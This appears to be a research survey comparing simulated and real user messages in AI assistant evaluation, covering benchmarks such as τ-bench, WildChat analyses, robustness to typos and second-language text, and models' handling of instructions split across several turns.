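Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of one tool, AskUserQuestion, which pauses the agent and gives the user structured options. The dataset contains 8,601 such calls, or 3.8 per 100 prompts across all agents, which is consistent with the 3% for Claude Code. Anthropic instead had Claude read the sessions and identify why it had stopped. The most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), while fewer stops were to clarify vague requests (13%). Anthropic's method would probably also count questions Claude asks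 at the end of an ordinary reply, which a count of tool calls would miss. Applying Anthropic's method to SWE-chat's public transcripts would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

Other differences may contribute:

- The mix of tasks affects the rate. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested.
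- Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026 and SWE-chat's from January to September 2026, so the model versions differ.
- Anthropic's users are a much broader group than open-source developers who publish their transcripts.

Anthropic's labels also come from Claude, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand, so neither study is conclusive on its own.

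The Anthropic study also lists reasons for interruptions, many of which are not corrections. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and 5% changed the requirements. In 17%, Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. An agent that treats every interruption as a sign of error would misread users in this last group, who may be happy with the work so far.

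### Users adapt to models

Comparisons between synthetic and human messages usually treat the way people write as fixed. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, tested this assumption with 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. They separated the task in each session's first message from the wording around it. In "can you please write a poem about rain", for example, "write a poem about rain" is the task and "can you please" is the wording.

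The researchers turned each part into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together, and counted a new type whenever a text was far enough from all of the user's earlier ones. For the 2,032 most regular users, the average number of types after $i$ sessions was close to

$$N_{\text{task}} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898, \qquad N_{\text{wording}} \approx 1.004 \ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

After 20 sessions, these formulas give about 14 kinds of task but only 3.5 kinds of wording. People keep bringing new problems to the model but ask for help in the same few ways, most of which appear within about five sessions. Shuffling the order of each user's sessions removed the growing similarity between neighbouring messages, so that similarity reflects a change over time.

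Over seven sessions, one user moved from messages containing "please" and "i need" to bare instructions with "simple words only" added at the end. Other users settled on different wording. The differences between users' wording didn't shrink with experience, and they stayed larger than the differences between one user's consecutive messages. A simulator that reproduced the average user might therefore resemble few actual users.

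It is less clear why people settle into the habits they do. Users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of this to early experience with the chatbot, but people who say "please" to everybody would produce the same pattern. Their statistical model includes a term for differences between users, but that term can't fully separate the two explanations because early use of a word is itself such a difference.

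These habits can change when people switch to a new model. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last messages to GPT-3.5 much more than those last messages differed from one another. These people chose to switch and may have been in the mood to experiment. Even so, the result suggests that the distribution of human messages, $p(m \mid z, h)$, depends partly on which model people are talking to. Logs from 2023 come from people who were used to GPT-3.5, and training on them would teach an assistant to expect those people's habits.

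All of this concerns opening messages. The closest evidence on corrections is Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do. Experienced users also let it act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. If so, more of their corrections would arrive while the agent is working. But people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and they may give it harder tasks.

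Anthropic's staff also intervened less as Claude Code improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is still unknown whether the wording of people's corrections also becomes more stable with experience. SWE-chat could help answer this, since 78% of its users contributed more than one session.

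## How simulated user messages differ from human ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models playing the same customers. The study used τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. In each of its 165 tasks, the customer gets written instructions with a goal and some constraints, and the agent can look up and change orders or bookings within company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers instead gave the instructions to 451 people, who chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and then rated it. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, for 495 conversations in total. The researchers then had 31 models play the customer with the same agent.

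One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human user wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it did not remember the order number. The human took eight turns to finish the task and GPT-4o took three.

### How the scoring works

The study compares messages on four dimensions:

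- Communication style covers length, politeness and habits such as using dashes or replying only "ok".
- Information pattern covers how much detail the user gives per message, and how much of it comes in the first two.
- Clarification covers expressions of uncertainty or certainty, and questions, including doubtful ones such as "are you sure?".
- Error reaction covers emotional words, accusations and changes of approach ("instead", "on second thought").

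Word lists and text patterns count these features automatically. For each feature, a Sørensen–Dice score compares the simulator's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

The score is 100 when the values are equal and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, so the score is $2 \times 1.0 / 30.0 \times 100 = 6.7$. Polite messages made up 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3% of people's, which gives $2 \times 15.3 / 64.3 \times 100 = 47.6$. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

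The score depends only on the ratio of the two values, so 0.1% against 0.3% scores 50, the same as 10% against 30%. Rare behaviours such as accusations therefore count as much as common ones. The score also compares averages, so a simulator that made every customer moderately polite could score 100 on politeness even if real customers ranged from curt to effusive.

Outcome calibration measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and compute the expected calibration error:

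$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$'s are the agent's success rates. If the agent did 10 percentage points better with the simulator in every group, the error would be 0.10.

The sixth component, Eval, measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six:

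$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + (1 - \mathrm{ECE}) \times 100 + \mathrm{Eval}\big)$$

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style ($D_1$) | 45.1 | 31.5 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern ($D_2$) | 86.6 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Clarification ($D_3$) | 74.5 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction ($D_4$) | 87.6 | 72.4 | 93.5 |
| Outcome calibration | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
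| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 71.2 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The human score of 92.7 is a practical ceiling because it comes from comparing the three groups of people with one another. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real people's messages, scored only 62.0.

The gap between simulated and human users is widest in communication style. Qwen3-235B, the best simulator on that dimension, scored 60.8, against 87.4 for people. This gap is partly hidden in the overall index because a third of the index measures task outcomes and ratings instead of messages. GPT-4o scores 71.2 overall despite scoring 31.5 for style.

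More capable models were reliably better at simulating users only within the GPT family. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

### Reactions to errors

Error reaction is the dimension most closely related to corrections. Zhou and colleagues report that simulators tend to change their approach without objecting, whereas people object. GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

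In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human user wrote "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation", gave another number, and later answered with just "No" and with "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o simulated the user in the same task. When the agent pointed out that a booking didn't match the trip, GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right number and asked the agent to help find it, but in the same message it told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched booking. An agent trained with this simulator would get permission to continue where a person might have stopped it.

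The statistics are weaker evidence than the example because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the counts cover all user turns, not only those that follow an error. A customer who writes "instead" may be correcting the agent or choosing another flight. The researchers also picked the example conversations to illustrate the pattern, so we can infer little from them about how often it occurs.

The word lists may also miss the corrections that matter most here. Judging by the paper's sample phrases, "Wrong reservation" contains no emotional word, accusation or change of approach. A simulator could match people on all three measures and still never write a message like that.

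The pattern also differs between models. On error reaction, GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 44.9, compared with 93.5 for humans. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed approach in 8% of turns, compared with 12% for people. So GPT-4o tends to change approach where people would object, but simulators in general do not share this pattern.

The human data has limits too. Zhou and colleagues paid participants in the United States, recruited through the research site Prolific, to play customers. These participants had no refund or flight at stake, so real customers might well complain more. The study also kept only the human conversations that passed screening by a GPT-5 judge. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the authors had found acceptable. If it was stricter with careless or curt participants, the remaining conversations would resemble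 the simulated ones too closely. Both problems would make the measured gap between simulated and human messages too small.

### Ordinary chats

Logs of real conversations involve no role-play, but researchers have to reconstruct what each person wanted. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) did this for 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. They gave each of 24 simulators a summary of the user's goal and let it talk to an assistant.

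To compare behaviour rather than wording, the researchers had a model describe how the user acted in each conversation. The descriptions covered how users made requests, responded to answers, gave background and expressed themselves, and what each message did, such as informing or confirming. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. They then compared the distributions of real and simulated conversations across the clusters using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and increases as they differ more.

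Real users also differ from one another, so the researchers matched each conversation with one in which another WildChat user had a similar goal. The divergence between these two sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The lowest divergence for any simulator was 0.246 for coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 for writing (UserLM-8b, whose training data overlaps with the test conversations). A simple classifier given the same vectors could tell real users from simulated ones 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator.

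Mehri and colleagues also examined which user behaviours Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce when simulating users on coding tasks. The simulator reproduced much of the content of corrections, including rejecting proposed solutions, asking for alternatives and pointing out errors. It did not reproduce real users' terse messages, businesslike exchanges and flat commands, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom write. An assistant trained with such a simulator would rarely encounter short, blunt corrections.

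Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence on coding slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing simulators can't help much when they resemble one another, and the divergence between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real users here, but it did poorly on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, scored nearly the same as Gemini on coding (0.247) but came last of 31 simulators on the index (46.9). The two studies use different tasks and measures, and a simulator that copes with an open-ended chat may fail to follow a detailed customer script. So a good score in one setting is weak evidence that a simulator is realistic in another.

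In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) present realsim, a framework that compares conversations on eight dimensions, from the user's intent to grammatical errors. They selected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user worked on one task for at least four turns. The conversations cover 16 areas, such as nutrition, travel and job applications. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks.

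Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, or about 21 per message, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation. A grammar checker flagged errors from GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 at less than a third of the human rate, though GPT-5.2 came much closer and in one version slightly exceeded it. Simulated users also disclosed more about their supposed lives, expressed more joy and gave the assistant much more positive feedback. On a distance measure where 0 means that the simulated mix of feedback types perfectly matches the real one, the prompted simulators scored 25 to 45 and UserLM-8b scored 6.7. UserLM-8b again had the advantage of training on WildChat.

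Readers can trust the feedback labels more for praise than for complaints. When the realsim researchers checked the labelling model against their own labels, it did fairly well on positive feedback and on messages with no feedback. Other kinds, such as explicit criticism and requests to try again, were too rare in the check to show how well the model recognised them.

Both studies changed the assistant as well as the user. The real people in WildChat talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whereas Mehri and colleagues' simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B and realsim's talked to GPT-4o-mini. A better assistant gives its users less to complain about, so the simulated users may have had more reason to be pleased. Matching real users with other real users can't correct for this, because both sides of that comparison come from WildChat. The change of assistant is less likely to explain the wordiness.

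### A deliberately bad assistant

Causing errors on purpose is the cleanest way to study how people react to them. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built two assistants for clothes shopping, one helpful and one that subtly misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and used a weakened product search. They paid 897 people to shop with the assistants and collected 4,146 conversations, about a fifth of them with the bad one. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn.

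On average, people reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 versus 0.38).

The researchers then tested three simulators based on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which said that real users are usually brief and that it should leave if it got too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. In the main test, the second and third simulators used only human conversations with the good assistant as data, but were tested with the bad one.

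In *ConvApparel*, the prompted simulator largely failed to adapt and stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to the summary on Google Research's blog (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). The other two simulators showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. They had learned something about how users react beyond the conversations they were trained on.

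This test is better evidence than the error-reaction score in τ-bench, because the researchers controlled how bad the assistant was and used the same assistants for people and simulators. But a simulator has no feelings to report, so a language model had to judge its frustration from the text. The test also covers only one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop, and it measures whole conversations rather than the message that follows a particular mistake.

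### Whether agents find people harder

Zhou and colleagues' agent completed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks when people played the customer. It completed more when most general-purpose models played the customer, and up to 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents by volunteering information and going along with mistakes.

The difference suggests that models do worse on human messages, but part of it may come from people making mistakes with their script. Someone who forgets to mention the second item they were supposed to return will fail the task, however well the agent understands them.

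In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to see whether the agent or the user was at fault. The agent alone caused 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulators, while the user alone caused 62.2% and 40.0%. They attribute the human errors to ambiguous messages as well as to misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. Some failures counted as the user's might therefore have been avoided if the agent had asked about a vague message. Still, because most failures with people were attributed to the user alone, the lower success rate with people is only weak evidence that agents misread them.

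Like the others, the study found that simulated users were more polite than human ones. Polite phrases appeared in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones, and questions appeared in 18.8% and 9.8%, respectively. The average number of words per turn was similar, which is compatible with the shortage of short messages in Zhou and colleagues' data. A person who writes "yes" and later a long explanation can have the same average as a simulator that writes two medium-length messages.

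Results also depend on which model plays the user and which people take part. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In the United States, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulations also predicted results less accurately for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first.

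The size of these calibration errors is less certain. Seshadri and colleagues grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, and appear to have used the same runs to calculate the simulated success rate. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks in the 0% group would therefore have had a higher success rate in new runs, whoever played the user. This probably explains part of the agent's 30.8% success rate on that group with users in the United States. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

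A simulator can match human outcomes without writing realistic messages. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, Zhou and colleagues' agent had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but the simulator scored only 26.4 for communication style. A benchmark with such simulated users could still give roughly the right success rate, which may be good enough for ranking agents, but a model trained on their messages would learn from unrealistic phrasing.

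### Prompting for realism

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator act more like a person on 50 tasks. Their prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Usual prompt | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain turns | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
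| Emotional turns | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness moved towards the human rate, but uncertainty overshot it, and emotion fell even though the prompt had asked for frustration. The match with task outcomes also got worse, with calibration error rising from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a single prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

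In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues got better results by describing one person at a time. They had 107 crowd workers use and rate nine assistants for maths tutoring or document writing. GPT-4o then played each worker, and a model rated the assistant in the simulated conversation. The researchers checked whether the two sets of ratings ranked the assistants alike, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. Giving GPT-4o a detailed profile of the worker raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The profiles covered habits such as message length, grammar and style of feedback, along with what the person understood or wanted.

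But GPT-4o extracted each profile from the conversation it then had to imitate, so the method needs a human conversation for every simulated one. It shows that a model can follow a description of an individual, which is easier than inventing a realistic range of people. Even with profiles, the simulators had trouble making grammatical mistakes and avoiding formal maths notation.

The range matters because people differ so much. In 12 of 34 pairs of workers who tried the same maths problem with the same assistant, one worker reached the right answer and the other didn't.

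### Why automated judges can miss the difference

Developers often check a simulator by having another model grade its conversations. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its simulated users scored 0.851 out of 1, while the users in a reference set of human-written dialogues scored 0.772. On realism alone, the simulated users scored 0.766 and the human-written ones 0.610.

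Gholami and colleagues do not conclude that their simulator writes more like a human than people do. The reference dialogues come from API-Bank, an older benchmark, and involve a different assistant and different tools. Many are short and read like test items. The simulated conversations are longer, wordier and more cooperative, and the judge tends to reward all three traits.

The grading scheme favours simulators. Realism and natural language make up only a quarter of the overall score. The rest goes to qualities such as clarity, relevance and progress towards the goal, which describe a helpful conversation partner better than a typical user. A simulator can also score well by being vague, because a message without specific details can't get them wrong. GPT-4o-mini included half as many specific names or items per message as Qwen3-32B, yet their overall scores were almost the same (0.858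 and 0.862).

A language model used as a judge may also be unable to tell simulated conversations from human ones. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and colleagues asked a Gemini model to sort the two. Before fine-tuning, it was right 57% of the time, barely better than the roughly 54% it would have scored by answering "human" every time. After fine-tuning on examples, it reached 99%. Even a simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92%, so the vocabulary differed clearly, but the model mostly failed to detect this before fine-tuning.

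Comparing the text as a whole can also hide the gap between simulated and real users, because requests for the same thing, such as a particular Python script, share many words even when the users behave differently. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw messages instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users.

Some differences between people and simulators don't appear in the text. In the shopping study, the judge's estimates of frustration had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with what the shoppers reported. Human raters reading the same conversations did no better, at 0.12, but they agreed with the judge much more closely (0.49). Agreement between a judge and human raters therefore doesn't show that either measures the user's feelings accurately.

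A detector trained on one simulator may learn that simulator's quirks and fail on others. Meshi and colleagues trained a detector on conversations from the prompted simulator, and it identified new conversations from that simulator perfectly. But it classified 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human, while a detector trained on the fine-tuned simulator identified all of them.

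## How models cope with misspelt, very short and piecemeal instructions

People misspell words, send messages of two or three words, and give the details of a request one at a time. Any of these habits could explain GPT-4o's lower score with a simulator trained on people's messages. Researchers usually study them separately by taking questions with known answers, inserting mistakes or splitting the text, and measuring how far a model's score falls. This lets them control exactly what changes, but the resulting messages are as artificial as a user simulator's.

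### Typing mistakes

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing mistakes. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters that different hands would type. It leaves numbers alone because changing them would change the right answer. At a rate of 10%, it makes one mistake for every ten words. English readers judged about 10 of 15 such sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the mistakes weren't based on the keyboard layout.

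The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. The effect of typos depended on the task. A 10% typo rate barely affected the Qwen models' judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. On school maths problems, their average accuracy fell from about 40% with clean text to 27% at a 70% typo rate. Larger models didn't always cope better. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

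A few typos had little effect on English scores. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen's average English score across all tasks fell from 62.3 to 58.8, while Gemma's rose slightly. Qwen's score fell three times as much in Bengali.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each instruction-tuned model with its pretrained base version, as a rough check on whether tuning damages a model's ability to read untidy text. The tuned versions did better on clean questions, but they often lost as many points to typos as the base versions did, or more. On the maths problems, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 at a 40% typo rate.

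These results suggest that ordinary instruction tuning doesn't remove the problem, but they don't show that it made the models more fragile. The same proportional loss takes more points off a higher starting score. Tuning also changes much more than the user messages a model has read, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those messages.

Simulated typos may also understate the effect of real ones. Zhao and colleagues inserted real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history and retested one Gemma model on the maths problems. With typos in 40% of words, it scored 42.7 when they were simulated and 36.2 when they came from Wikipedia. At 70%, the scores were 38.8 and 16.4. But some of the Wikipedia edits replace one word with another of a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. Both rates are also far higher than most people's.

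### Second-language English

People who write in a second language may also drop articles or change the word order. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, imitated this with a rule-based program that rewrites English as beginners with eight different first languages might write it. They then added typos with the same program as Zhao and colleagues. The table shows the accuracy of two of their four models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The second-language figures are averages over the eight first languages.

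| Version of the problem | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 76.9% |
| Typos at 40% | 94.3% | 69.2% |
| Typos at 70% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Second-language style | 77.2% | 57.5% |
| Second-language style and typos at 70% | 70.2% | 40.8% |

GPT-5.2 handles typos well, but its score drops by almost 20 points with the second-language rewriting. When the problems contain both, the total drop is roughly the sum of the two separate drops.

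However, the rewriting often changed the question itself. When the researchers compared a sample of altered prompts with the originals, only 60% to 73% of the second-language versions, depending on the first language, kept both the meaning and the information needed for an answer. These figures cover six benchmarks, not just maths, but they are low enough that lost content could explain most of GPT-5.2's drop. People who write in a second language usually know what they want and can choose words that convey it, unlike a rule-based program.

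In the same check with typos, human reviewers thought that only 63% of prompts still had their content at the 70% typo rate, yet GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the maths problems. The two figures come from different prompts, and the program that adds typos leaves numbers unchanged, so they aren't a fair comparison of people and GPT-5.2. Still, they give little reason to think that a strong model can't read bad spelling.

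Typos do more harm when a task depends on exact spelling. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge model compares replies to open-ended requests, a typo rate of 70% lowered GPT-5.2's score only from 92.2% to 91.4%. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows precise rules, the score fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the typos may alter keywords that the automatic checker looks for. In a correction, "teh other one" is harmless, but a wrong letter in a file name could lead an agent to a different file.

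### Training on damaged instructions

One possible remedy is to include flawed instructions in the training data. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, took about 123,000 training examples and damaged the instructions in six ways. They deleted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), deleted random words, shuffled words, replaced words, inserted words, or added misspellings. They did not change the text that the instructions referred to. They fine-tuned four base models on versions of the data in which between 0% and 100% of the instructions were damaged.

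The table shows their accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when every test instruction was damaged too.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.1% | 70.1% | 70.8% |

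Tuning on clean instructions can make a model worse at handling damaged ones, but this happened to only one of the four models. After clean tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell four points on damaged tests and stayed the same on clean ones. Tuning it on damaged instructions instead recovered most of the loss. The other three models improved on damaged instructions even when tuned only on clean ones.

The gains from noisy training were small elsewhere too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the larger Llama model improved from 71.4% to 72.8% on damaged questions, and the other three models improved by half a percentage point or less. The losses were also small. The larger Llama model's score on clean maths problems fell from 82.3% to 80.2% when half of the training instructions were damaged, but was 82.0% when all of them were. Effects on toxic and untruthful answers differed between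 models.

The maths scores on partly damaged test sets are not usable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.6% with no damaged questions, 12.6% with a quarter of them damaged, and 44.6% with all of them damaged. Accuracy shouldn't rise as more questions are damaged. The scoring appears to have counted correct answers only on the damaged questions but divided by the total number of questions.

Noisy training does surprisingly little harm. In another experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction, and the smaller Llama model did no worse on clean maths problems afterwards (58.0%, compared with 56.0% after ordinary training). They suggest that a model can often infer the task from the accompanying text. If so, the training does little to make the model rely on the instruction.

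That could be a disadvantage for corrections, where every word may matter. Many standard lists of stop words include "no", "not" and "other", so deleting stop words would turn "no, the other one" into "one". After training on damaged instructions, the larger Llama model answered correctly in published examples with misspellings or missing stop words, but failed in others where an important word was missing or replaced. Misspellings are probably the safest of the six kinds of damage for training on corrections, because they usually leave the meaning recoverable.

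### Repairing the instruction first

Models can also repair a damaged instruction before they follow it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, call this self-denoising. They gave a model a few examples of damaged and repaired instructions, asked it to repair a new one, and then used the repaired version for the task. They measured the loss as

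$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the damaged instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}}$$

Self-denoising cut the average drop rate for misspellings from 7.7% to 1.6%. It helped less with replaced words, where the rate fell from 17.4% to 13.0%. Across all tests, it reduced the drop by 41.7%, while a model fine-tuned to repair instructions and allowed several attempts reduced it by 59.2%.

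The tests used two small, older models (Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large) on three classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The researchers also searched for the most damaging edits, so ordinary typos would probably do less harm to begin with.

A short correction such as "No, the other one" contains no mistake, so a repair step that reads only that message has nothing to fix. If the step also reads the conversation, it can expand the message into "open the 2026 budget", but it must first work out what the user means, which was the hard part. A wrong guess would also reach the assistant as a clear instruction, with no sign that the original was ambiguous.

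### Requests in several messages

A correctly spelt message can still be too short to act on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* studies this by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o divides each instruction into short messages with one detail each, and the researchers check and edit the result by hand. GPT-4o-mini then plays the user, revealing at most one message per turn, whichever best fits the conversation.

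In one example, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The opening message asks how long it will take him to get ready. The remaining pieces give the reason, his speed (20 an hour), his target (60) and a complication (2 melt every 15 minutes). If the complication comes last, an assistant could already have answered three hours, since 60 divided by 20 is 3. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so the right answer is

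$$\frac{60}{20 - 8} = 5 \text{ hours.}$$

Suppose the assistant patches its old answer instead of starting again. In three hours 24 snowballs melt, and making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, so it answers 4.2 hours. This is wrong because the snowballs keep melting while Jay replaces them.

Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they got an instruction in pieces than when they got it all at once. The test covered more than 200,000 conversations and six kinds of task, including code, database queries, maths and summaries. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

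Rewording doesn't explain the loss, because the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces in a single message. The scoring also favoured the split version, since a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt.

On code and maths, conversations in which the model first tried to answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This gap is consistent with models guessing early and then relying on the guess, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the conversations with early answers may have involved different problems. Training a model to wait is a better test of this explanation.

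### Aptitude and unreliability

The paper divides the loss into two parts. It runs each instruction ten times and scores every run from 0 to 100. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly the model's best performance, and unreliability is the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = P_{90}, \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The paper concludes that the models can still do the tasks, but much less consistently.

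Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, and for those, these measures are too coarse to support such a sharp division.

| Successful runs out of ten | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that went from ten successes to two would have lost most of its ability to do the task in practice, but its aptitude would be unchanged. The average loss of 39% does take such drops into account.

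Simple fixes had limited effects. A system prompt warning that details might arrive later raised scores by about 1%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, still left unreliability at about 30. Repeating all the earlier details in every new message brought a larger improvement, of 15% to 20%, but scores stayed below those for the full instruction.

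### Training models to wait

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for recognising that it doesn't know enough yet. In some training conversations, they withheld part of the problem. The reward at the end was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the problem is complete and the answer is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if a piece is missing and the model abstains} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

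Training started with complete problems in one message, then moved on to problems split into two pieces, then three, up to five. The model advanced when its average reward reached 80% of what it had earned on the complete problems.

Before training, Qwen3-8B's score on instructions split across several messages was 62.6% of its score when the same pieces came in one message. After training, it was 75.1%. The model also recognised when information was missing 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Ordinary supervised training on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, barely changed the 62.6% figure.

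The balance between the two rewards matters a great deal. The researchers varied the share of incomplete problems when they trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Incomplete problems in training | Split score relative to one message | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
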